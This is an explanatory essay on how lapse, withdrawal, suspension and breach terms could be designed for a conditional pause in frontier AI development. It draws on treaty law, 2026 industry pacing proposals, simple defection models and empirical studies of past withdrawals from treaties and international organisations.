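# Lapse and withdrawal clauses in a conditional AI pause

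## What a conditional AI pause is and how such agreements end

A conditional AI pause is a commitment by companies or states to stop or cap frontier AI development, which binds each party only while enough others are also bound. "Frontier" refers to the most capable existing models and the ones their developers are training to replace them. Parties set this condition because a developer that stops alone gives up its position and may achieve little, since its rivals carry on. By early December 2026, no group of companies or governments had publicly concluded such an agreement, though the heads of several leading laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

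Suppose five laboratories promise not to train any model above a certain size as long as at least four of them take part. Four is the participation threshold, the number of parties or share of computing power that the pause must cover to be binding. If one laboratory leaves, the other four are still bound, but if a second leaves, the remaining three are free. If the threshold is instead 80 percent of the relevant chips, and the five laboratories own all of them, a laboratory with 30 percent can end the pause by leaving, while the pause would continue if only a laboratory with 5 percent left.

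A pause can also depend on conditions other than participation. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. The two conditions are easy to combine, since a failed test could start a pause and the participation threshold could determine whether it continues.

### Five ways a pause stops binding

The simplest way for a pause agreement to end is to expire. If the parties agree to an eighteen-month pause, for example, their obligations end on a date they all knew from the start.

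Lapse means that every party's obligations end automatically once a stated condition fails. In the example, this happens when the second laboratory leaves. Nobody has to decide anything or accuse anyone, and nobody can know the date of a lapse in advance.

Withdrawal is one party's lawful and lasting departure from an agreement under its terms. Treaty lawyers also call it denunciation, and Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, treats the two words as interchangeable. A treaty with many members normally continues for the rest after one state withdraws, but a treaty between two parties ends when either leaves.

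Suspension temporarily halts some or all obligations without ending the agreement. In a pause, even a three-month suspension may have lasting effects, because a party that trains a model during that time cannot easily unlearn what it found out when it resumes its obligations.

In the fifth ending, which has no legal form, a party breaks the promise, perhaps in secret, but formally remains a member. A breach is "material" if it is serious enough under treaty law to let other parties suspend or end their own obligations. Whether a state has withdrawn or committed a breach can depend on procedure. Helfer explains that a state that tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party and may be violating the treaty from the day it stops complying.

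Any of these can set off the next. After the first of the five laboratories leaves, the other four know that one more exit would free everyone, and none wants to be the last to restart. A cascade is a chain of exits in which each departure gives the next party a reason to leave.

### What treaty law supplies when the drafters leave a gap

The fallback rules for states are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Under Article 54, which covers the ordinary case, a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting the other states that have agreed to join.

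Article 56 covers treaties with no clause on ending or leaving. A state may not leave such a treaty unless the parties demonstrably intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. There is no similar default rule for lapse. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership drops below the number needed to bring it into force, so drafters who want a treaty to lapse must include a clause that provides for it.

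The second exception in Article 56 is vague because its drafters disagreed. Helfer traces the argument through the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the text. Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting in 1957, presumed that a treaty without an exit clause lasts indefinitely unless all the parties agree to end it, with exceptions for some types, such as alliances and commercial treaties. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, rejected that presumption and sorted treaties by kind. He proposed that states could leave trade agreements, alliances and treaties for technical co-operation, but that peace and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The Commission split over Waldock's lists, and the compromise left the "nature" of a treaty undefined.

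An AI pause without an exit clause would raise the old dispute over whether states may leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal. States that wanted to preserve the pause would call it disarmament. A state that wanted to leave might call it scientific co-operation, or stress that a pause is temporary by design. The last argument has some support. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected North Korea's 1997 attempt to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights partly because the covenant lacked the temporary character typical of treaties with an implied right to leave, whereas a pause is temporary almost by definition.

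Leaving out the exit clause does not reliably keep states in either, and mostly leads to disputes over whether a departing state has left. Helfer lists several states that claimed to quit treaties or organisations with no exit clause, and others that did not give the year's notice. The United States announced its immediate withdrawal from an optional protocol on consular disputes.

### Why a company's pledge is different

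These rules do not apply to a company's promise. Article 1 of the United Nations convention limits it to treaties between states, and Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A company that makes a public pledge therefore faces no presumption against withdrawal and need not give twelve months' notice, and its rivals cannot invoke the treaty-law definition of material breach. If the laboratories sign a contract, or a legislature turns the pledge into law, then contract law or the statute will govern withdrawal. Otherwise a company can withdraw by changing the pledge on its website. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed the central commitment from its safety policy in February 2026.

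A mixed arrangement is probably more likely than a pure treaty or pledge. Governments would agree on the pause and impose it on their companies through national law. The Vienna rules would determine when a government may leave, and a laboratory's freedom to restart would depend on what its government did next.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The nearest thing to an offer came in June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that they "expect" Anthropic would slow its work, or stop it for a time, if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. The systems for checking on one another would have to exist first, and they do not. The word "expect" predicts what the company would do without binding it, and the text doesn't specify how many other developers would be enough. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what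 triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they proposed no answers and did not discuss what happens if a participant leaves halfway through.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July by employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The page listed 1,171 signatories at one early count, and Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, put the number above 1,300 by 4 August. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the statement asked for preparation and did not ask for a change in the current pace. It created no obligations, so there was nothing to withdraw from. Dean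 Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This matters for the design of withdrawal clauses because a pause between two parties ends as soon as either one leaves.

On September 3, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Nine days later, Anthropic's chief executive published a three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis backed the plan's direction within hours. In one step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, regardless of what others do. The other two steps, coordination among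 companies in democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on others. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training.

In the essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei did not present this limit as an exit term, but it would work much like one, since the slowdown would end when the lead ran out. It leaves open who measures the lead and whether a company may act on its own estimate.

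On 29 September six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but again argued for slowing it. Anthropic also adopted some small measures of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and proposing a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry. *Dario Amodei quantifies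 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) found the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. They are also unconditional, with no participation threshold, and Anthropic, which calls them "an experiment", can stop whenever it likes.

The June text, the July statement and the legislators' call contain no terms for leaving, but two published proposals for an international AI agreement include detailed ones.

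### Why one exit could do so much damage

A state that leaves an AI pause may gain an advantage within months that is hard to reverse, whereas leaving a fisheries treaty lets a state take more fish each season, which the others can see and respond to. Anthropic describes the incentive this way: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos, and the equipment they need has many innocent uses.

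The size of a secret violator's advantage depends on two delays. The detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by the other parties. The restart time is how long a paused party then needs to resume frontier development at full scale. The violator's head start is at least the sum of the two. If, for illustration, the detection lag is four months and the restart time is two, the head start is at least six months. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, six months is one and a half doublings, so the violator's models would handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as anyone else's when the others resumed full-scale development. A lone violator might progress more slowly than a whole competing industry, or faster if its models were doing much of the research.

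The twelve months' notice in Article 56 looks odd by the same arithmetic, because twelve months is three doublings, or a factor of eight. The notice protects the remaining parties only if the departing state keeps to the pause during that year, and they would need some way to check that it does.

It is less certain that such a lead would last. The argument that it would depends on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors. If this takes hold, a developer six months ahead could use its better models to pull further ahead. Anthropic's own essay includes a scenario, which it describes as unlikely, in which progress stalls or runs short of chips and electricity. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap with American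 ones, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent lead. The irreversible lead is therefore a forecast, but it matters to a drafter because a party that believes in it will want to leave at the first sign of trouble.

### The choices in front of a drafter

The first question is how easy it should be to leave an agreement. An easy exit may reassure a government or company that would otherwise refuse to join, but it may also let one defection end the whole agreement. The history of withdrawals from other agreements is the best available evidence on which effect is stronger.

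The drafter then has to decide whether the pause lapses on the day participation falls below the threshold, after a delay, or only if the remaining parties choose to end it. The drafter also has to set the grounds for withdrawal. A treaty can let a party leave for any reason, or it can borrow the supreme-interests clause from arms control, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The drafter must also set the notice period (the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the obligations) and decide what a departing party still owes the others. Finally, the drafter has to decide how the other parties can respond if one cheats. They might suspend some obligations, or they might use an escalator clause, which lets them exceed a limit in proportion to another state's excess without leaving the treaty. Companies drafting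 a pledge face the same questions, but they have no treaty law to fill the gaps they leave.

The answers depend on one another. If parties can leave freely and the participation threshold is high, a single party can end the pause for everybody by leaving. With a lower threshold, the pause may continue among the remaining members.

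## Why easy exit can help an agreement and how it can ruin one

The idea that a right to leave makes states readier to join a treaty dates back to at least 1933, when Harold Tobin wrote, in a study quoted by Helfer, that such a right "facilitates the securing of the consent of doubtful states", because they need not fear that changed conditions will make the treaty inconvenient or dangerous. Other writers distrusted the practice, including the lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who called it "a mask for anarchy" in 1969. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), a study of how and why states leave, quotes Jenks's phrase.

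### The insurance argument

A government negotiating a treaty has to guess how the other parties will behave and how burdensome its own promise will be years later. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy against guessing wrong. A state that can leave easily risks less by joining, so more states sign, and they accept stricter terms than they would without a way out. For example, a government might accept a hard cap on training runs if it knew it could resume once a rival broke the cap. The drawback is that every other party can leave just as easily.

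Easy withdrawal can also take the place of other protections, because a state that can leave has less need to limit what the treaty covers or to add special safeguards. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* attributes this point to Richard Bilder's 1981 book on managing the risks of treaties. In an AI pause, governments that felt unable to leave would probably ask for exemptions for military systems, medical research or models already in training, and each exemption would make cheating easier to hide.

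A lawful exit also gives an unhappy state an alternative to cheating. A withdrawing state gives advance notice and stays answerable for earlier violations, whereas a state that breaches often does so quietly. Helfer sees open withdrawal as a kind of respect for the rules. It also has practical value in an AI pause because there is no detection lag, so the other parties can begin to prepare on the first day.

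The evidence that governments value this insurance is fairly good. Exit clauses vary too much to be boilerplate. Helfer found six basic types in the drafting handbooks, with many variations in the notice required. An expiry date can serve a similar purpose. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argued that states might not commit at all if they expect circumstances to change what they get from a treaty, and that a fixed term can insure them against this. In a random sample of 146 treaties, two-thirds had a fixed term, and fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater. These findings show that governments bargain over exit terms, but not that any particular state would have refused to sign without them, which is the claim a drafter of an AI pause most needs to test.

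States also use exit clauses to protect themselves from being outvoted. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examines international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and finds exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that need unanimity. In its model, a core of states can push through new policies and a weak group cannot block them. Suppose membership is worth 10 to the weak group. If the group cannot leave, the core can impose a policy that makes it 15 worse off. If it can leave freely, the core has to keep that loss below 10 or the group will leave. An exit clause may therefore restrain the core even if no state has ever used it.

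States would have reason to want an easy exit from an AI pause, because some of its rules would be set after they signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let an Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made worldwide each year. A chip-making country joining the treaty could not know how tight that limit would become.

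### Why leaving should cost something

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) makes the argument more exact by modeling when such clauses help.

In the model, two identical countries trade one good over many periods. Both gain if both keep tariffs low, but each is tempted to raise its own. In every period an unforeseen shock, such as a fall in import prices, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement and the other side retaliates, which may end the arrangement. An escape clause lets the government raise its tariff for that period, pay an agreed penalty and then return to the low tariff. The other country does not retaliate,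 partly because it may want the same relief later.

The two countries bargain over the size of the penalty before trade begins. If it is too low, governments escape so often that the agreement achieves little, and if it is too high, they ignore the clause and abandon the agreement when a bad shock comes. Rosendorff and Milner find that escape clauses with a penalty between these extremes make cooperation deeper and longer-lasting. Such clauses also make cooperation easier to start. When a bargain will last for decades, each side holds out for a better share, and the option to deviate later in exchange for a penalty lowers the stakes of the first negotiation.

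Rosendorff and Milner's result supports exit with a penalty, a condition that people who cite it in favor of easy exit leave out. The result is also somewhat hard to apply to an AI pause. Their escape clause allows a temporary suspension, but a pause must also deal with lasting withdrawal. The shocks they consider come from domestic politics, whereas the greatest fear in a pause is that a rival will cheat. A government can also remove a tariff the next year and leave its partner roughly where it was, but reinstating a suspended AI pause would not restore the partner's position in the same way. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, including those from the SALT talks on strategic weapons, have no such escape clause. For a pause, the penalty would have to take away most of the technical advantage gained during the exit, and a fine probably could not do that.

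### How easy exit does harm

If a state can leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, other states learn little from its promise about what it will do when the promise matters. Helfer accepts this and says drafters have to compromise, because loose terms encourage self-serving departures, while very tight ones deter states from joining or push them into violations when compliance becomes more burdensome. John Setear, a legal scholar whose work on the ozone treaties Helfer discusses, thought that banning exit outright was presumably best where states are tempted to free-ride. Helfer replies that this makes sense only once every state that matters has joined, a stage that an AI pause has not reached.

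Some experimental evidence suggests that exit harms cooperation less than one would expect, but it offers little reassurance about an AI pause. In 1984 John Orbell and colleagues let players leave a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, in return for a fixed sum. They predicted that the cooperators would leave, since cooperators earn less, but Helfer recounts that more of the defectors left. A player who left that game was no longer affected by what the others did, whereas a state that leaves an AI pause is still exposed to everyone else's AI, and they to its.

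A large party can also use the right to leave as a threat. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed them to change and later went back. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities forced developing countries to accept new trade terms as a package by quitting the old world trade agreement and joining its successor. Helfer points out that a notice period helps with this tactic, because the departing state can extract concessions before it has lost anything.

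Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, adds that how much states care about exit depends on how they expect their power to change. A state that expects to grow stronger gives up future bargaining power if it accepts a treaty that is hard to leave. A government that believed its laboratories were catching up would therefore have reason to ask for an easy exit from a pause, even if it intended to comply.

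Exit clauses can protect weak states too, as Daßler and colleagues would argue with some justification, but a threat to leave works only if the other parties want that state to stay. In an AI pause, a party's leverage depends more on what it controls than on its size. According to the draft treaty on superintelligence, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI. A party with that much control over supply could bargain as a great power does, while a country with two modest data centres could leave without changing anyone else's obligations.

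The remaining objection is that easy exit can affect how states behave while they are still members. A party that expects others to leave will avoid giving up anything it might need again. It may keep its chip clusters intact, hold research teams together and stockpile hardware, all without breaking the pause. These reserves also help anyone who wants to break out of the pause. The draft treaty includes a power to limit chip production to stop parties from building up a stock that would let them reach superintelligence sooner after withdrawal.

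Easy exit can also deter defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. If an agreement leaves computing capacity in place, under verification, any party can defect quickly, but the others can restart quickly too, so the defector has trouble building a large lead. This idle capacity becomes more dangerous the longer a violation goes undetected. If the other parties would notice a violation within weeks, their idle chips deter it, but if they notice only after a year, the violator will already have used its own chips to get ahead.

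### When a cautious state would join

A simple inequality shows how these considerations pull against one another. A state is deciding whether to join a pause with one rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival defects and *B* the gain to the state from a pause that holds, compared with racing. If the rival defects, the state loses *s* for every month it stays bound while the rival races. It stays bound for the detection lag, *d*, and then for another *n* months until it is free to respond. It joins if

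(1 − p)B > p · s · (d + n)

The left side is the expected gain from a pause that holds, and the right side is the expected loss from betrayal. To illustrate the insurance argument, let *B* = 100, *s* = 20, *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 2. If the state is free four months after discovering the defection, the gain is 70 and the loss is 0.3 × 20 × 6 = 36, so it joins. If it has to wait twelve months, the loss rises to 0.3 × 20 × 14 = 84, which exceeds the gain, so it refuses. The longest wait it would accept is a little under ten months.

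The calculation so far assumes that the rival is equally likely to defect whatever the exit terms, but the objectors say that easy exit makes defection more likely. Joining is worthwhile until *p*, the probability that the rival defects, passes about 0.45 with a four-month wait, or about 0.26 with a twelve-month wait. The table gives the expected net gain from joining for a few combinations of *p* and waiting time.

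| Wait after discovery | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 68 | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| 4 months | 56 | 34 | 12 | −10 |
| 12 months | 24 | −14 | −52 | −90 |

An easier exit can persuade a state to join, but it can also leave that state with a worse agreement than the stricter rule would have. If a move from twelve months to four leaves the risk at 0.3, a state that would have refused accepts comfortably. If the same move raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.4, the state still joins, but its expected benefit falls from 24 to 12.

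A month of detection lag counts as much in the inequality as a month of waiting. If the state needs a year to discover a defection, its expected loss is 72 even if the pause stops binding it as soon as it finds out, and at *p* = 0.3 it will not join. No exit clause can make up for monitoring that slow. Restart time also counts, and adding two months of it to the four-month wait raises the expected loss from 36 to 48.

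### What the inequality leaves out

The effect of easy exit on *p* depends on why the rival would defect, which the inequality does not explain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to cooperate if the other does and defects only because it doubts the other will. If that is right, fear drives defection, and a quick way to respond may lower *p* by making cooperation less frightening. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes instead that a state gains most by racing while its rival is paused. In that case the motive is temptation, and anything that makes it easier to break away raises *p*. Much of the disagreement about exit terms is about which description fits the United States and China, and neither work can settle that with a model.

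*B* also depends on a government's beliefs. A government that thinks an unrestrained race is twice as dangerous might put *B* at 200, and would then join even with a twelve-month wait, by 140 to 84. The governments most afraid of AI therefore have the least need for an easy exit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) similarly assumes that states more convinced of the danger will care less about preserving their sovereignty, which includes a plausible way out. An easy exit is therefore mainly a way to attract doubtful governments, which are also the most likely to use it.

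In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause, and either can secretly resume. Each scores 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race openly, 3.2 if it resumes undetected, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that secretly resumes therefore gains 0.7 over complying if it succeeds, and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. With these scores, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a country, but only if its government reasons in averages. A country that resumed anyway at those odds would succeed about two times in three.

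The inequality takes the detection lag as given, but in the model discovery costs money. No country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating, and the less time it has to respond, the more intensive the monitoring has to be. With Gan's figures, the cost of the necessary monitoring equals the gain from cooperating when a country has 6.89 months to discover a breakout and act. At the start of the pause the leader has 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch up. But both sides' computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme would advance faster, and after two years the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. The agreement stops being supportable after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never begins. The inequality keeps the loss per month at 20 for ever, which is too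 optimistic for a long pause.

Gan's example assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it discovers a breakout. Any notice period it had to serve first would be deducted from its 12 months. A wait of more than about five months would leave less than 6.89 months on the first day, so the two countries could not sustain an agreement. The exact figure deserves little weight, since Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind it, but with any values, a delay in responding shortens the time in which the response can work. In the same example, a follower that broke out would overtake the paused leader only for a time, and the leader would still reach the final milestone first, so the danger depends on what a country could do with a temporary lead.

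A response also has to be worth making. Gan shows that a country restarts only if the strategic position it recovers outweighs the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe in a race. A government that joined because it thinks racing could kill everyone may decide to stay paused even when a rival cheats. If the rival foresees that, the right to leave does not deter it from cheating. With more than two parties, *p* can also change as the agreement goes on because of the risk of a cascade.

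### Two delays that drafters often treat as one

The *n* in the inequality is the time a betrayed state has to wait, not the time the first state to leave has to wait, although a single notice clause usually sets both. For example, as Finke describes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one party's notice ended the treaty two years later, so the state that wanted to build and the states that had to respond were bound for the same time.

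People who favour easy exit mostly worry that states will not join if they could be held to the pause while a rival breaks the agreement and races ahead. Those who favour hard exit worry that the first state to leave will gain a lead. A drafter can address both concerns by setting a long delay before the first party's withdrawal takes effect and a short one for parties that leave in response.

In the table's terms, suppose that a twelve-month delay for a first leaver keeps the risk of defection at 0.2, while a four-month delay lets it rise to 0.4. Joining is then worth 24 to a state under a uniform twelve-month rule and 12 under a uniform four-month rule. It is worth 68 if a first leaver has to wait twelve months but a betrayed state only one. The numbers are invented, but separate delays would beat either uniform rule with other numbers too, as long as the responders' short delay does not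 itself tempt anyone to defect.

The published proposals differ less than they seem to because they start from different delays. Finke recommends four months' notice so that members can respond if a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. Without such an outsider, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

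The draft treaty on superintelligence requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, to allow time to certify that the departing state will be unable to build dangerous AI. Its drafters focus on the first state to leave because they worry that others would follow. The draft also gathers chips into monitored facilities, partly so that the other parties could disable them if a state persisted in violating the agreement. If that worked, the others would not need to restart, and a long notice period would harm them much less. If it failed, they would be in the position of the state in the inequality that refused to join.

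Setting a long delay for the first state to leave and a short one for states that respond creates two problems. A state in a hurry may cheat instead of announcing its departure, which leaves the others without advance warning and forces them to detect the violation themselves. A government that wants to leave early also has an incentive to claim that it is responding to another state. Most arms control treaties would allow this because, as Helfer notes, they let the departing state judge for itself whether the events it cites have occurred. The short delay therefore needs a trigger that the state using it cannot declare on its own, such as a finding by inspectors or another state's formal notice of withdrawal.

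## What past withdrawals did to the agreements left behind

Weak evidence from environmental treaties suggests that states sign less readily when a treaty lets them leave quickly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an easy exit made it safer to join.

### Notice periods and signatures

Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, collected the texts of 619 environmental agreements from 1994 to 2014, each with at least three parties, and recorded how much notice a departing state had to give. They estimated how the notice period changed the odds that a given state would sign a given agreement. They modeled states and treaties as a growing network to account for the tendency of popular treaties to attract more members, and controlled for other features of each treaty, including its subject,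 how demanding it is and whether it provides for sanctions.

The main analysis covers 2004 to 2014, and an appendix repeats it for the decade before. The table shows the coefficients as odds relative to an agreement with exactly twelve months' notice, the default period in the Vienna Convention.

| Notice required | Share of agreements | Odds of signature, 2004–2014 | Odds of signature, 1994–2004 |
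|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months | about 2% | 10.7 | 0.02 |
| Exactly 12 months | about 34% | 1 | 1 |
| Less than 12 months | just over 25% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| None stated | about 36% | 0.57 | 2.4 |

In the later decade, treaties with long notice periods had far more signatures, and those with short notice periods had far fewer. This fits poorly with the insurance argument, which assumes that states value a quick way out. A likely explanation is that a notice period applies to every member. A state that accepts eighteen months' notice gives up some freedom to leave but gets eighteen months' warning before any other member can. Where members are tempted to free-ride, that warning may be worth more than the freedom, and Koremenos and Nau had already found longer notice periods in treaties with that problem. A doubtful state may therefore want protection against other members' exits as much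 as it wants to be able to leave.

These figures are weak, however, because two percent of 619 is about a dozen agreements, and one or two very popular treaties could account for the tenfold difference. In the earlier decade the effect reversed, and agreements with long notice had hardly any signatures. Peacock and colleagues conclude that the effect changed over time, but with so few treaties the reversal could also be due to chance. When they counted ratifications, which bind a state, instead of signatures, which mostly signal intent, the odds for long notice fell from 10.7 to 2.8. The result for short notice is more reliable because it rests on more than 150 agreements, but it also disappears in the earlier decade.

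Negotiators also choose exit terms to suit the treaty, so the agreements with short notice may differ from the rest in other ways. The same three researchers later examined 2,090 environmental agreements in *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry* (Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock, 2021). They found escape and withdrawal clauses more likely where a treaty sets up a decision-making body and its members are very unequal in power. Weak states want protection in case a strong one takes control of that body. A treaty of this kind might attract few signatures because weak states distrust it, whatever its exit clause provides. The 2020 study seems never to have appeared in a journal, since the bibliography of IEADB, the database that supplied its treaty texts, lists the later article but not the earlier one.

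Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred notice periods they already knew. A state that had signed four agreements with a given period had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed one. They attribute this to advisers who favour familiar wording, and expect such habits to matter less when the stakes are high. States were also more likely to sign treaties that allowed some flexibility, such as reservations and exceptions, while provisions for sanctions cut the odds of signing by about 85 percent. This suggests that drafters of a pause could attract members without making it easier to leave.

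Peacock and colleagues also say that committing to 24 months' notice is little more burdensome for a state than committing to 12. That is plausible for most environmental treaties, but not for an AI pause.

### Which departures proved fatal

The broadest test of whether one departure can make a whole agreement collapse comes from international organisations, which have members, budgets and secretariats as well as treaties. In the largest study so far, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted 136 as dead because they had fallen below three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved their secretariats.

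An ordinary withdrawal made no detectable difference to the risk of the organisation's death in the following year. Only about 13 percent of withdrawals were ever followed by the organisation's death, and only 7 percent of deaths followed a withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that a state usually leaves because its preferences have diverged from those of the other members, who remain content and may agree more easily without it.

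Founders were an exception, because when one left, the organisation's risk of ceasing to exist rose about fivefold, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 times to nearly twenty. Some of these departures look more like symptoms than causes, and a founder may be the first to see that an organisation has outlived its purpose. Founding states left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, for example, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

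Surprisingly, organisations seemed more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. Economically powerful members are states in the top fifth by economic output and the three largest economies in each organisation. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, five died, compared with about a quarter of the whole sample. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011, and all of them survived.

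The model estimates that an organisation has practically no risk of dying in the year after a powerful state announces its exit, but this does not show that a pause could survive the loss of a great power. An estimate that close to zero usually means that no organisation in the group died during the period measured. About half of the powerful states also came back. When von Borzyskowski and Vabulas separated withdrawals of all kinds by whether the state returned, those followed by a return were associated with longer survival and permanent ones with a higher risk of death, though the second result was only borderline significant. Much of the low estimate for powerful states may therefore come from states that later rejoined.

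The evidence on several members leaving together is also weaker than it first appears. The estimates imply that an organization's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, nearly doubling when 30 percent do. But departures on that scale are rare, and the estimates are so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, did report that the risk increased with the share leaving. The published finding is best read as a failure to detect a danger rather than evidence that none exists.

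The sample also leaves out some of the most fragile cases, because a state whose departure would wreck an organisation can often get what it wants by threatening to leave, and then stays. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that what a state would lose by leaving affects whether it threatens to leave and whether it does. The states that did leave may have chosen to leave organisations that could survive without them.

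An agreement can survive a withdrawal without restraining the country that left. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 because of the commission's moratorium on commercial whaling. The commission continued with a more united membership, but the moratorium no longer bound Japan. An AI pause could likewise survive while a former member trained larger and larger models.

### The organisations most like a pause

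A few organisations in the study tried to restrict supply, as a pause would, and they did much worse. The International Bauxite Association brought together producers of the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which mined about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991. It had a diversified economy and exported other minerals, so its interests often differed from those of the other producers. Other important members also left, and the association ran short of money and was defunct by 1997.

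The International Tin Council ended in a similar way. Its treaty expired in 1982, and two founding members, the United States and Brazil, left by not signing the next one. New technology had already reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the council were selling more of it. By 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price, and it dissolved in 1990.

The strength of a body that limits supply depends on how much of the market it covers. When a large producer leaves, it benefits from the remaining members' restraint, and each of them has more reason to stop limiting supply. A pause would work in much the same way, with frontier models as the product. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also point to a general turn towards free markets in these years, which weakened support for quotas, so the departures were not the only cause. Even so, these cases are a better guide to a pause than the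 hundreds of organisations that mostly exchange information or set technical standards.

### Threats, returns and chains of exits

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), a brief based on their earlier book, counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. States carried out only about one in ten threats to withdraw. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, but it won lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended.

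This means that a state that announces it will leave a pause is often bargaining. The other parties would do well not to dissolve the agreement on the first day, but they might feel that waiting was too risky. If one state's notice immediately freed all the others, a bluff could end a pause that nobody wanted to end.

About half of the states that left an organisation later returned to it, some much sooner than others. Indonesia left the International Monetary Fund in 1965 and returned in 1967, while the United States stayed out of UNESCO from 1983 to 2003. A returning member can pay its dues again and take up its old seat. In an AI pause, however, the remaining members would have to decide whether to readmit a party that was now ahead of them in AI development.

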